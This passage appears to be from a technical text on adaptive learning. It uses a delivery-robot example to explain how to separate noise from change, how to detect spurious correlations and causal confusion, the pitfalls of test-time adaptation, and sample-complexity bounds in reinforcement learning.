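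### Two causes of the same surprise

The Kalman filter requires the volatility v and the stochasticity s in advance. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* that the filter's step size depends on how many trials there have been and not on what happened in them. A deployed robot rarely has these values, so it has to estimate them from the same outcomes it is learning from. This is hard because volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes more variable, and a learner that tracks only how often its predictions are wrong cannot tell which one has increased.

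The mistake matters because the two call for opposite responses. Piray and Daw simulated four environments with low or high volatility and low or high stochasticity. Applied to their settings, the steady-state formula gives these step sizes:

| | Stochasticity 1 | Stochasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volatility 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Outcomes vary least in the top left environment and most in the bottom right one, yet both call for the same step size.

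The order of the outcomes separates the two causes. Suppose corridor A was blocked on ten of its last twenty trips. The corridor is probably just unreliable if the blocked trips are scattered among the clear ones, but it has probably changed if they are the ten most recent. Volatility makes successive outcomes resemble each other because a shift in the true value persists into later trials, while stochasticity weakens the resemblance because luck on one trial has no effect on the next.

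Under the filter's assumptions, a learner can use this to measure both quantities. The change from one outcome to the next has variance v + 2s. Successive changes have covariance −s, because an unusually high outcome makes the change before it positive and the change after it negative. The learner can therefore get s from the covariance, then subtract 2s from the variance to get v.

Slow drift is hard to measure this way. When v/s is 0.01, drift accounts for only half a percent of the variance of these changes, and a small error in s will hide it. For outcomes a hundred trips apart, drift accounts for a third of the variance. A robot therefore needs a long record to tell a slowly drifting corridor from a stable one, though it can detect a sudden deterioration from a short run of trips.

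Piray and Daw built a learner that estimates v and s at once. It keeps many guesses about their values, runs a Kalman filter for each guess, and gives more weight to those that predict the outcomes well. In the four simulated environments, it estimated both quantities correctly on average, raising its step size when volatility was high and lowering it when stochasticity was high.

They then disabled one half of the learner at a time. The version that could not estimate stochasticity attributed all surprise to change, so it learned faster when outcomes became noisier. The version that could not estimate volatility attributed all surprise to luck, so it learned more slowly when the world changed faster. Both versions adjusted their step size in the wrong direction, which is worse than not adjusting it. A robot that learns faster whenever its predictions fail makes the first mistake if the failures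 are due to luck.

Piray and Daw used the full model to explain two findings from animal experiments that had seemed to conflict. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate electric shock. Those that then heard a few tones without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In the other, some animals received a reward after every cue and others after only half of the cues. When the rewards stopped, the second group took longer to stop responding. Unexpected outcomes sped up learning in the first case and slowed it in the second. The model reproduces both results because surprises after a stable period suggest a change, whereas surprises throughout training suggest noise.

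### How well people separate noise from change

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, tested 70 people on a task where only the order of the outcomes could distinguish noise from change. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes that carried a win and a loss of up to £1 each. They saw the outcomes of both shapes, so they also got evidence about the one they rejected.

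In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped between a low and a high range every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, individual amounts had a standard deviation of 35 pence instead of 5. A block with high volatility and low noise therefore covered much the same range as one with low volatility and high noise.

Participants correctly used a higher step size when volatility was high. More noise should have lowered their step size, but it had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, it raised the step size. This error does the most harm when volatility is low and noise is high, because almost everything participants are reacting to is chance.

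To find out why, Pulcu and Browning compared the participants with a computer model that tracked both causes. The intact model adjusted properly to both. Removing its ability to track noise made it far more sensitive to noise than the participants were. The version that matched the participants best tracked both causes in coarse steps, especially noise, and often misclassified noisy periods as volatile. This match is weak evidence because the researchers had tuned the coarseness to each participant's choices. It is more persuasive that the tuned model also helped to explain changes in the participants' pupil size, which it had not been tuned to fit.

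Other experiments show that people can do better. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (2024) reports two large experiments in which people adjusted in the right direction to both noise and volatility. Fang and Piray (2026) found the same in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, where 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created the volatility, and the wind created the noise. On average, participants moved the bucket further after an error when the bird moved more, and a shorter distance when the wind was stronger. A second experiment with 723 people gave the same result for outcomes with only two possible values, which is closer to the corridor problem.

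A likely reason for the difference is what the participants knew. Fang and Piray used a cover story to tell people that the bird and the wind were separate, but not how strong either was. Pulcu and Browning told people only that the best option might change. Even with the cover story, 349 of the 2,532 participants showed a clear reversed response to noise, and 315 showed one to volatility.

A designer can give a machine the same advantage by building both noise and change into its model from the start, but the machine still needs enough data to estimate them. For a single quantity, such as how often one corridor is clear, noisy outcomes can provide enough. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* also covers a form of value learning over several steps, but in that case its method for adapting the step size needs additional runs from a simulator that can start in any state, which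 a robot at work cannot do.

### Sudden changes and repeated failures

The Kalman filter assumes that the world drifts, but a corridor can also close overnight. Suppose there is a 5% chance that corridor A closed for renovation over the weekend. If it is open, it is still blocked on 20% of trips by chance. The probability that it has closed after k blocked trips in a row is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

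The probability of a lasting change starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one blocked trip, 57% after two and 87% after three. A single clear trip would bring it back to zero.

When to switch depends on both this probability and the alternative. After one blocked trip, A's chance of being clear on the next trip is 0.79 × 0.80, or 63%. Corridor B's chance is 70%, so the robot should take B for the next delivery, but it should not conclude that A has closed, because A is probably still open. If the robot cannot see A from a distance, trying it again loses only about 0.07 deliveries on average, and one clear trip would show that A is open.

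The puzzle games from the previous section, in which a chest that won't open with its key may need a hammer, use the same numbers. The hammer is a worse alternative than corridor B because it is useless on an ordinary lock. If p is the probability that the lock has changed, the hammer works with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The hammer is the better choice once p exceeds 44%, so an ideal player switches to it after the key fails twice.

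Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained their models on nine million games played by a scripted player that switched with exactly the ideal probabilities. The models copied it closely. For example, they chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure. They also learned how often each kind of lock changed. For locks that change 30% of the time, the ideal belief that the lock has changed is already 68% after one failure, and the models chose the alternative tool 67% of the time.

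Reinforcement learning moved the models' choices toward the better option in each situation, not simply toward switching. After two failures, the trained models were more likely to pick the hammer. After one failure with a reliable lock, when the key is still the better choice, they picked the hammer 10% of the time, down from 22% before training. After one failure with an unreliable lock, they picked the alternative tool 84% of the time, up from 67%. On new puzzles, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and an ideal player.

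One drawback was that the models' choice probabilities no longer matched the odds that a lock had changed. The reward depended only on whether the player got out of the room, not on whether those probabilities were accurate. Anyone who read the trained models' 77% preference for the hammer after two failures as a 77% chance of a changed lock would overestimate the evidence for change.

The improvement also depended on the example games showing the switch often enough, and success was nearly all or nothing. Across 210 runs at all levels of rarity, the model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some but not all in 19. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, but its preference for that tool still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule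 to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

The count from the previous section, the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, predicted which runs would succeed, but the number of attempts did not. A run had even odds of success when the expected number of such groups was about 35.

This explains why the same amount of practice can give very different results. With 102,400 attempts divided into groups of 4 or 16, nine out of ten runs learned to switch. With groups of 256, only one in ten did, because a second winner in the same group adds little. When the large groups were shown each puzzle eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts, all ten runs learned to switch. When the researchers split a fixed amount of training into eight fresh starts from the original model, only three in ten sets produced a successful run, compared with nine in ten for one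 continuous run.

The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training method. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups. The largest model had 85 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also examined a language model with seven billion parameters, but it made too many invalid moves to be trained on whole games. On single decisions, it was less likely to switch after one failure when its original association between tool and obstacle was stronger.

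A system that learns after deployment may learn little about rare changes, even from a lot of experience. A delivery robot usually gets one attempt at each delivery, and it may rarely try an unfamiliar response to a blocked corridor. It can then collect thousands of rewards for its normal routine while learning almost nothing about what to do when that routine stops working.

### Tracking in a world that does not change

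The argument for a fixed step size has so far depended on the world changing. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that a learner can also benefit from continual adjustment, which the paper calls tracking, when the rules of the world stay the same. The alternative, converging, is to settle on the single solution that works best on average.

Suppose a cleaning crew that the robot cannot see blocks corridor A for 10 consecutive trips out of every 50. The crew's schedule never changes, and A is clear on 80% of trips in the long run. A robot that has converged on this figure always takes A and completes 80% of its deliveries. A second robot knows that B's success rate is 70% and sees on every trip whether A is clear. It uses a step size of 1 for A, so its estimate for A is just the latest outcome. This robot loses one delivery when the crew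 arrives, uses B until it sees that A is clear again, and completes 92% of its deliveries.

If the same number of blocked trips occur at random, the second robot completes only 78%, because it keeps avoiding A after blockages that don't predict the next trip. Tracking therefore helps when successive outcomes resemble each other, which is also what distinguishes volatility from stochasticity. It must also make up for information the learner can't see or remember. A robot that had learned the crew's schedule would complete 94% without tracking.

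The original demonstration was similar. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes it in detail. A simulated agent wanders at random among ten black and ten white positions. On some steps it looks at the color, and it has to predict what it will see. It can store only one number. The best fixed prediction is a 50% chance of black, which gives an average error score of 0.69, where zero is perfect. Agents that kept adjusting their prediction scored 0.10 when they looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%. The advantage shrank because an agent that looked less often was more likely to have crossed into the other color since its last look. Agents whose updates used very large step sizes did worse than the fixed prediction.

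The second experiment used Go on a small five-by-five board. One program learned a single set of values from 250,000 practice games against itself. The other started each real game from scratch and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. The second program won between 62.5% and 86.5% of their games, depending on how much detail the programs could represent, and used less than half as much computing time. For example, although a move in the center is usually good, the second program could discover that a corner move would win the current game.

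AlphaGo, a later and much stronger Go program that beat the best human players, kept its network weights fixed during play but simulated many continuations from the current position before each move. This practice is easy in a board game, where a program can play thousands of simulated games between real moves. The robot has to track using real trips, and each one adds noise to its estimate.

The learner can also adjust the step size. Sutton's 1992 IDBD algorithm gives each quantity its own step size and adjusts it to reduce prediction error. In effect, the step size grows when successive errors point the same way and shrinks when they alternate. Sutton and colleagues found that this greatly improved long-term performance in the black-and-white world, but made little difference in a comparable problem where the learner only had to converge.

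A learner can also combine a slow estimate with a fast one. Koop reports an experiment by David Silver in which a Go program played 200 games against GnuGo, a standard opponent, on its weakest setting. The program won 5% of the games using only long-term values, 18% using only values learned during the current game, and 32% using both. A delivery robot could keep a long record of each corridor and a separate, quickly changing adjustment for today's conditions. A bad morning would affect its next few choices without erasing what it had learned over the past year.

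## False correlations that more data does not remove

A well-chosen step size stops the robot from overreacting to chance, but it does not help when two things really are correlated in the data for a reason the robot cannot observe.

Suppose a cleaning crew works in corridor A during 25% of the robot's trips, and its trolley blocks the corridor on 80% of those trips. Nothing else blocks A, so A is clear on 80% of all trips. The crew puts a wet floor sign at the entrance when it starts. The robot can see the sign but not the crew. In its log, A is blocked on 80% of the trips with a sign and on none of the others.

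A chance correlation weakens as the log grows, but this one becomes more certain. After 25 trips with a sign, the 80% figure has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and after 2,500 such trips the error is 0.8 points. The robot is right that signs and blockages go together, but it can't learn from the log that the crew causes both.

The link is useful while the crew keeps to its routine. A robot that takes B when the sign is out and A otherwise completes 92.5% of its deliveries, compared with 80% if it always takes A. Then the building's managers tell the crew to put the sign out only after cleaning, while the floor dries. The crew now cleans during a quarter of the robot's trips, and the floor dries during a different quarter. A is always clear when the sign is out, and blocked on 27% of trips when it is not. With the same rule, the robot now completes only 72.5% of its deliveries, fewer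 than if it ignored the sign, even though A is as reliable overall as before.

The hot stove effect makes this rule hard to unlearn, because the robot avoids A whenever the sign is out.

A small experiment would have exposed the problem in advance. A person could have put the sign out on ten randomly chosen trips and had the robot take A each time. If the sign itself led to blockages, about eight of the ten trips would be blocked, but if the crew was responsible, about two would be. A cutoff of five blocked trips would give the wrong answer at most about 3% of the time. This kind of deliberate change, called an intervention, can distinguish the two explanations because a random choice, not the crew, decides when the sign appears. Thousands of ordinary trips under the old routine could not distinguish them.

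### Effects mistaken for causes

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, is prone to a version of this error. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light predicts it very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better, even though it has less information.

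To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out recordings but led to lower scores in play, so a test on recorded data would have favored the worse policy. The same was true in an earlier driving simulation they cite, where a policy with access to the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

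Their remedy is to find out which inputs matter by acting. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, so they train one policy network to work with any of them by hiding random inputs and telling it which ones are hidden. They then run the policy with different inputs hidden and use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the total reward. In two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of trial runs and performed nearly as well as a policy without the misleading input. On one of the tasks, a rival method needed about 1,500 runs to match it.

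The alternative is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions of the policy disagree most. This also helped in the control tasks but failed in the Atari games. Both approaches need inputs that separate causes from misleading cues, and they did worse when the researchers mixed the inputs together.

The reward test works for the brake light because the policy's own braking controls the light. It would not work for the wet floor sign. Under the crew's old routine, hiding the sign from the robot lowers its deliveries from 92.5% to 80%, so the sign would pass the test as relevant. The robot's choice of corridor does not affect the crew, so its trips do not change the correlation between the sign and the blockage.

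Later researchers looked for remedies that need fewer trial runs or less help from the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common case, in which the policy repeats its last action, and needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each run starts to find which inputs to hide from the policy, without asking the expert anything. Under the paper's assumptions, the method never hides an input that the expert used.

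Imitation can also fail when the expert sees something the learner can't. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that plain copying can match the expert's performance when there are no unseen confounders, but isn't guaranteed to when there are. One alternative is to learn a different strategy, which *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on Atari games with key information hidden from the learner. In one game, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher whose location the learner can't see. The demonstrator played proactively, but the learner adopted a more reactive style and scored higher.

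Larger models and more data also reduce causal confusion in some cases. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games, using about 7,000 hours of human play. To test whether a model's predictions depended on the screen or just continued its previous actions, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes and measured how much the predictions changed. Larger models relied more on the screen, and so did models trained on more data, except when there was very little data.

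The same pattern appeared in a small version of the brake-light problem, where deeper networks learned the correct rule faster. The network can see the obstacle there, and following the light gives the wrong answer whenever an obstacle appears or disappears, so the data contain many examples that count against the false rule. The robot's log contains no such examples, because the crew is invisible and the sign is the best predictor available. Scale can help a learner find a cause only if that cause is in its data.

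### Training on combinations that never occurred

Designers can prepare a policy for correlations that may fail after deployment by breaking those correlations during training. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Traffic is heavier by day because people are more active then, not because of the daylight, and the car can't observe that activity. A policy that learns to expect empty roads at night may fail when a big event brings heavy traffic after dark.

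Conventional robust training adds random errors to what the policy sees or to how the world responds. Small errors never produce a busy night, while large ones produce so many impossible situations that the policy becomes too cautious. Ding and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across changes in the unseen factor. They proved that in some tasks a conventional robust policy falls short of theirs by at least an eighth of the maximum possible reward, however large the errors added in training.

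Since nobody can observe the factor, the algorithm imitates a change in it. It takes a recorded situation and replaces the value of one feature with the value from another record, chosen to differ as much as possible in that feature and as little as possible in the others. For example, it might give a quiet night the traffic of a busy day. A learned model then predicts what would happen next. A penalty on the number of inputs the model uses encourages it to drop features it doesn't need. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered records.

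They built eight simulated tasks with cars and robot arms. In four, the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task. In the other four, both linked features mattered, such as the positions of a door and its handle, and the test combined them in new ways. Scores are scaled so that a standard algorithm tested under its training conditions scores 1.

| Task | Standard algorithm, link broken | Ding and colleagues' method, link broken |
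|---|---|---|
| Traffic and brightness | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Door and handle | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Range over all eight tasks | 0.08–0.81 | 0.61–1.04 |

With the links intact, their method scored between 0.92 and 1.06, so the protection did little harm to performance. Conventional robust training sometimes did worse than no protection. The method worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of the records, gave no protection at 1%, and did badly everywhere above 80%.

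The method can also break a true link by swapping a feature that affects another. Ding and colleagues tested it only on short lists of measurements, not on camera images. The method assumes that the unseen factor affects what the learner observes but not the reward directly. A robot whose camera shows both the sign and the trolley would fit this assumption, and the swaps would teach it to ignore the sign and watch for the trolley. The robot that sees only the sign would not benefit, because a model trained on its log would predict a blockage behind every sign, including those the algorithm added.

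### Using change to expose a false link

A deployed system can't always run experiments, but its environment sometimes changes on its own. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, use these changes to detect spurious features. If a feature is only indirectly linked to the outcome, the strength of that link is likely to vary over time. A learner that updates after every example will then keep changing that feature's weight, while the weights of reliable features settle.

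Their experiment uses handwritten digits in red or green ink. The learner must classify each digit as below five or not, but the researchers reverse 25% of the answers at random, so the digit alone allows 75% accuracy. Ink color predicts the answer with 80% accuracy in some periods and 90% in others, so it is the better predictor throughout training. The periods switch every 10,000 examples on average, and the learner receives no label for the current one. In the final test, the correlation reverses, and color gives the right answer only 10% of the time.

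For each feature, the method keeps a running mean u of its weight w, and a running variance v. Both change only when the feature is present:

u ← 0.999u + 0.001w

v ← 0.9999v + 0.0001 × (w − new u) × (w − old u)

After a long warm-up, the method gradually excludes features with above-average variance and includes the rest. Javed and colleagues compared it with invariant risk minimization, a 2019 method that searches for features with the same relation to the outcome in every environment. Invariant risk minimization requires each example to be labeled with the environment it came from.

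| Method | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy with the color link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85% | 10% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with the periods labeled | 75% | 75% |
| Invariant risk minimization, latest example only | 85% | 10% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with replay | 85% | 10% |
| Javed and colleagues' method | 75% | 75% |

Replay, which stores past examples and trains on random samples of them, did not help even with 500,000 stored examples. Shuffling mixes the 80% and 90% periods into a steady 85%, so nothing causes the weight on color to change. Javed and colleagues' variance measure also failed on shuffled data. Detecting a spurious feature, like separating volatility from noise, depends on the order of events.

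In a harder version, the learner had to find useful features in the images by itself. The method reached 69% accuracy both in training conditions and with the link reversed. To save time, however, the researchers computed the variance from batches sorted by period, which gave the method information that a deployed learner would not have. They checked that the result closely tracked the true online measure. When they held the color link at 85% throughout training, the method kept color, because a false link that has never varied looks the same as a true one. It scored 84% in training conditions and 14% after the reversal.

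A learner can also mistake a true cause for a false correlation, because a true cause can vary in strength. If builders narrow corridor A, a trolley that once left room to pass will block it, and the learned weight on trolleys will change.

The time needed to collect examples is a bigger obstacle for the robot. The warm-up in the main experiment lasts 500,000 examples, and the paper's appendix gives a higher figure. At 100 trips a day, a single robot would need almost 14 years to make 500,000 trips. A hundred robots sharing a chronological log would need about seven weeks.

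Ignoring a spurious feature also makes a robot perform worse while the correlation holds. Ignoring the wet floor sign loses 12.5 deliveries per hundred under the crew's old routine and saves 7.5 under the new one, so it is better overall only if the new routine applies to more than 62.5% of trips. A robot that can detect the switch quickly may do better to keep using the sign and watch for when the correlation ends.

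### Whether continued training is a cure

The Alignment Forum post *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling* argues that even a system that keeps learning from more varied data would not correct every false link. Its example is a model that has learned that people in shorts buy ice cream but has no data on the weather. If people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days, the right prediction depends on how sunny the place is, so no single figure is right everywhere.

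The same thing happens if the robot's company combines data from two buildings, one on the old cleaning routine and one on the new, with an equal number of trips with a sign from each. In the combined log, A is blocked on 40% of those trips, when the true figures for the two buildings are 80% and 0%. More trips from both buildings will only make the 40% more precise. If the company recorded which building each trip came from, the model could learn a separate figure for each.

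A reader of the post objected that a confused model could fail at first, learn from the consequences of its decisions and stop being confused. The reply was that further training with the same objective may only teach the model the newest spurious link, which will work until the next change. In the colored-digit experiment, the ordinary online learner trained continuously and still relied on color. If it had kept training after the reversal, it would probably have learned the reversed link and scored about 90%, without learning any more about the digits themselves.

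Suppose the company retrains the robot after the crew's change, using cameras that record both corridors on every trip. The robot learns that a sign means A is clear. Its deliveries recover to 80%, but that number alone doesn't show that the problem is solved. If the crew returns to its old routine, the robot will run into a blockage on four out of five trips with a sign.

The post acknowledges that learning by acting in the real environment would be better than passive retraining, but leaves open whether it would be enough. That depends on what the system varies when it acts. If the robot chooses its corridor by coin flip, the time of day no longer affects the choice, which would correct the day-and-night mistake from the first section. The coin flip also shows how often A is blocked behind a sign under the current routine. But the crew still decides when the sign appears, so these trips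 can't show whether the sign matters unless someone also moves it.

A model can learn how to run such experiments from records alone. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to copy an expert that changed each of five linked variables in turn, then used the results to raise the value of one of them. The test included a link between two variables that was absent from all the training examples. The model ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward, but it could not do this by observing the variables without changing them.

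In a second set of tasks, three features always indicated the same answer in training. When the features later indicated different answers, models that had also learned to predict written explanations naming one of them relied on that feature. This suggests that a note from the staff saying the trolley is what blocks the corridor could save the robot many trials. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems had only a few variables and that active learning is often more effective.

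Newer agents do not reliably use this ability. *CausalGame* (2026) tests language-model agents in survival games with hidden causes. Agents could survive by trial and error without working out why their choices succeeded. In one family of games, only two runs reached the best outcome, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored between 65% and 68% at every reasoning setting, and more time to reason made no consistent difference. An agent that succeeds by trial and error has learned what works under present conditions, and its success is little evidence of what it will do when those conditions change.

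### Training on confident guesses

Some systems keep adapting even though nobody tells them whether they were right. A camera system that meets fog for the first time, for instance, may have no correct labels for what it sees. Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Tent, a widely used method from 2021 that trains a model to be more confident. It reduces the entropy of the model's predictions:

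H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. For a choice between two answers, entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each answer 50%, 0.33 when it gives one answer 90%, and 0.06 when it gives one answer 99%. Tent changes only the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so each update takes little compute and can change the model only in limited ways.

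The method assumes that confident predictions are usually right. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that the update strengthens the leading answer whether or not it is correct. Suppose the robot sees a wet floor sign and is 90% sure that A is blocked. Tent will make it more sure even though nobody has checked the corridor, and even after the crew has changed its routine. At the extreme, a model can reach zero entropy by always giving the same answer with complete certainty. The survey lists several safeguards against this, including one that rewards varied answers across each batch of inputs.

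*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) showed that confidence can be least reliable where a spurious feature is strongest. It used Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. In the group of images where the model did worst, its most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. When the model was confident and wrong, it tended to focus on the background. Earlier adaptation methods left the model less accurate on this group than no adaptation.

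The paper's own method, DeYO, checks what a prediction depends on before training on it. It scrambles the image so that the bird's shape disappears and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the model was using the bird rather than something else, so DeYO trains only on those images. It beat the unadapted model on the worst group. DeYO works because its designers knew in advance that shape is a reliable feature. For the robot, they would have to know that trolleys matter and signs don't, which is what the robot had failed to learn.

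DeYO can also go wrong when there is no obvious spurious feature. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on heavily blurred images, changing only the random seed. The five models ended up almost equally confident, with entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so confidence could not be used to pick the best one. Their method instead adapts several copies of the model at once, pushes them to rely on different parts of the input and averages their predictions. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in their main tests. Averaging helps when the copies make different mistakes, but they may all share a mistake that the original model learned in training.

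A simpler precaution is to update less. *SPeaR* (2026) skips batches the model is already confident about, because further training on them corrects little but still changes the model. The average gain was small.

Many deployed systems don't need to train on their own guesses, because the real outcome arrives later. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) makes this point about forecasting, where a model can compare yesterday's prediction with what happened and learn from the error. The delivery robot finds out within minutes whether the corridor it took was clear, but not whether the one it avoided was. If it trained on its own confidence about the avoided corridor, it would strengthen the belief that led it to avoid that corridor.

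## How missing information raises the number of trials needed

The robot can use real outcomes to correct a false belief only if it collects enough of them. It needs the fewest trips when it sees the whole situation and the result of every trip. When some of this information is missing, it can need more trips than any robot could make in its working life.

### Telling two corridors apart

In the easiest case the odds are fixed, nothing is hidden and every outcome is visible. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the usual formula for comparing two groups, which for the corridors reads

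trips per corridor = (z₁ + z₂)² × (variance in A + variance in B) / gap²

z₁ depends on the accepted chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and z₂ on the required chance of detecting a real one. For the usual choices of 5% and 80%, *Statistical primer* lists values of 1.96 and 0.842. With variances of 0.16 and 0.21 and a gap of 0.10, the robot needs about 290 trips down each corridor, or 580 in all.

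Halving the difference between how often two corridors are clear quadruples the number of trips needed to tell them apart, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips. Telling a corridor that is clear 80% of the time from one that is clear 79% of the time would take about 25,600 trips down each, but choosing the wrong one loses only one delivery in a hundred.

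A robot that only has to pick a corridor needs fewer trips. After 100 trips each, B leads 4% of the time. But a robot that always declares one corridor better will do so even when the two are identical, and the stricter test limits that mistake to 5% of such cases.

Clever scheduling does not help much. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a lower limit on the average number of trials for any method that must find the better option with a given reliability, whatever the true rates are. For these corridors and a reliability of 95%, the limit is about 316 trips, however the robot divides them and whenever it decides to stop. Dividing them equally is within 1% of the ideal. Each further corridor requires more trips, and those with rates closest to the best corridor's require the most.

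### Many places and delayed rewards

Most tasks take more than one choice, and the result of an early choice may show only later. For a fully observed decision process, theorists have settled how many episodes (complete runs of the task) a learner needs in the worst case. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

S × A × H³ / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the shortfall in total reward that the designer will accept. Each step pays between 0 and 1.

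Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, used a family of deliberately difficult tasks to prove that no method can do better. The learner waits in a lobby, chooses when to leave, walks to one of many rooms and takes an action there. It then lands in a good state or a bad one with equal probability, except that a single combination of departure time, room and action makes the good state slightly more likely. The bad state gives no reward. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from a fixed point after the last moment for leaving the lobby, so leaving early earns nothing extra.

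There are about H × S × A combinations to check. Ignoring constants, the good state is worth H, so a combination that adds ε to the expected total raises the probability of success by only ε/H. By the corridor formula, detecting a gap of that size takes about H²/ε² trials. Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the bound. If the same rules hold at every step, the time of leaving doesn't matter, and the bound loses one factor of H.

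Suppose the robot does rounds among 20 places, with ten steps per round and three possible moves at each step, and its designers accept a loss of 1 out of a possible 10. The bound is then 60,000 rounds, or 6,000 if the rules do not depend on the step. If each round is twice as long and the permitted loss stays the same, the bound of 60,000 rises eightfold.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that meets the limit. Earlier algorithms met it only after a very large number of episodes. One from 2017 needed about S³AH³ episodes first, which is 24 million for this robot. The 2023 algorithm achieves the best possible order of regret from the first episode, but the worst-case loss still grows in proportion to the number of episodes during roughly the first S × A × H episodes (600 here).

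Real tasks are often easier than the worst case. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the loss shrinks when outcomes are nearly deterministic, because there is less randomness to average out. A perfect simulator, in which the learner could try any action in any state on demand, would not improve the worst-case order, because the difficulty comes mainly from the noise and the number of possibilities, and only partly from the need to reach them.

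A robot with a camera has too many states to count. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results that replace the number of states with a measure of the problem's structure. If rewards and movements depend linearly on d known features, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough. With five features, the robot above would need 1.25 million episodes, more than if its 20 places were treated separately. But that figure stays the same even if the robot can tell a million situations apart, while the first bound would rise to three billion. Steier warns that applying such a result to the features of an arbitrary neural network breaks its assumptions and gives false confidence.

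### When the state is hidden

Both bounds assume that the robot always knows its location. Suppose instead that it reaches the far wing through ten identical junctions, turning left or right at each. The corridors look the same after a wrong turn, and the robot learns only at the end whether it has arrived. There are 1,024 possible sequences of turns. With 20 junctions there are 1,048,576, and at 100 trips a day the robot would need about 14 years to try half of them.

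The combination lock is the standard example of how hidden state raises the number of trials needed. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe the general version in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* The learner is in either a good or a bad state, and the two produce identical observations until the last step. It stays in the good state only if it takes the correct action at every step, and after a mistake it can't return. The number of episodes any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

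The robot lacks only feedback along the way. Nothing in the lock is random, so there is no noise to average out. If a light at each junction showed whether the robot was still on the right path, it would learn the correct turn at one or more new junctions on every failed trip, and would know a 20-junction route by its 21st trip at the latest.

### Problems that reveal a little

The lock is an extreme case, since in most real situations the observations reveal something about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues define a class of such problems, called weakly revealing, using a table with a column for each hidden state and a row for each possible observation. Each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. A problem is weakly revealing if no mixture of some hidden states produces the same observation probabilities as a mixture of others. The table's smallest singular value,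 α, measures how far the problem is from failing this condition.

For example, the robot might use a microphone to detect whether the cleaning crew is in corridor A. If the microphone is right 90% of the time whether or not the crew is there, α is 0.8. If it is right 55% of the time, α is 0.1. At 50%, it is no better than guessing, so α is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

A single observation may not be enough to tell the hidden states apart, particularly if there are more states than kinds of observation. The definition therefore has a more general form, which requires that the states can be distinguished using the next m observations and the actions taken between them.

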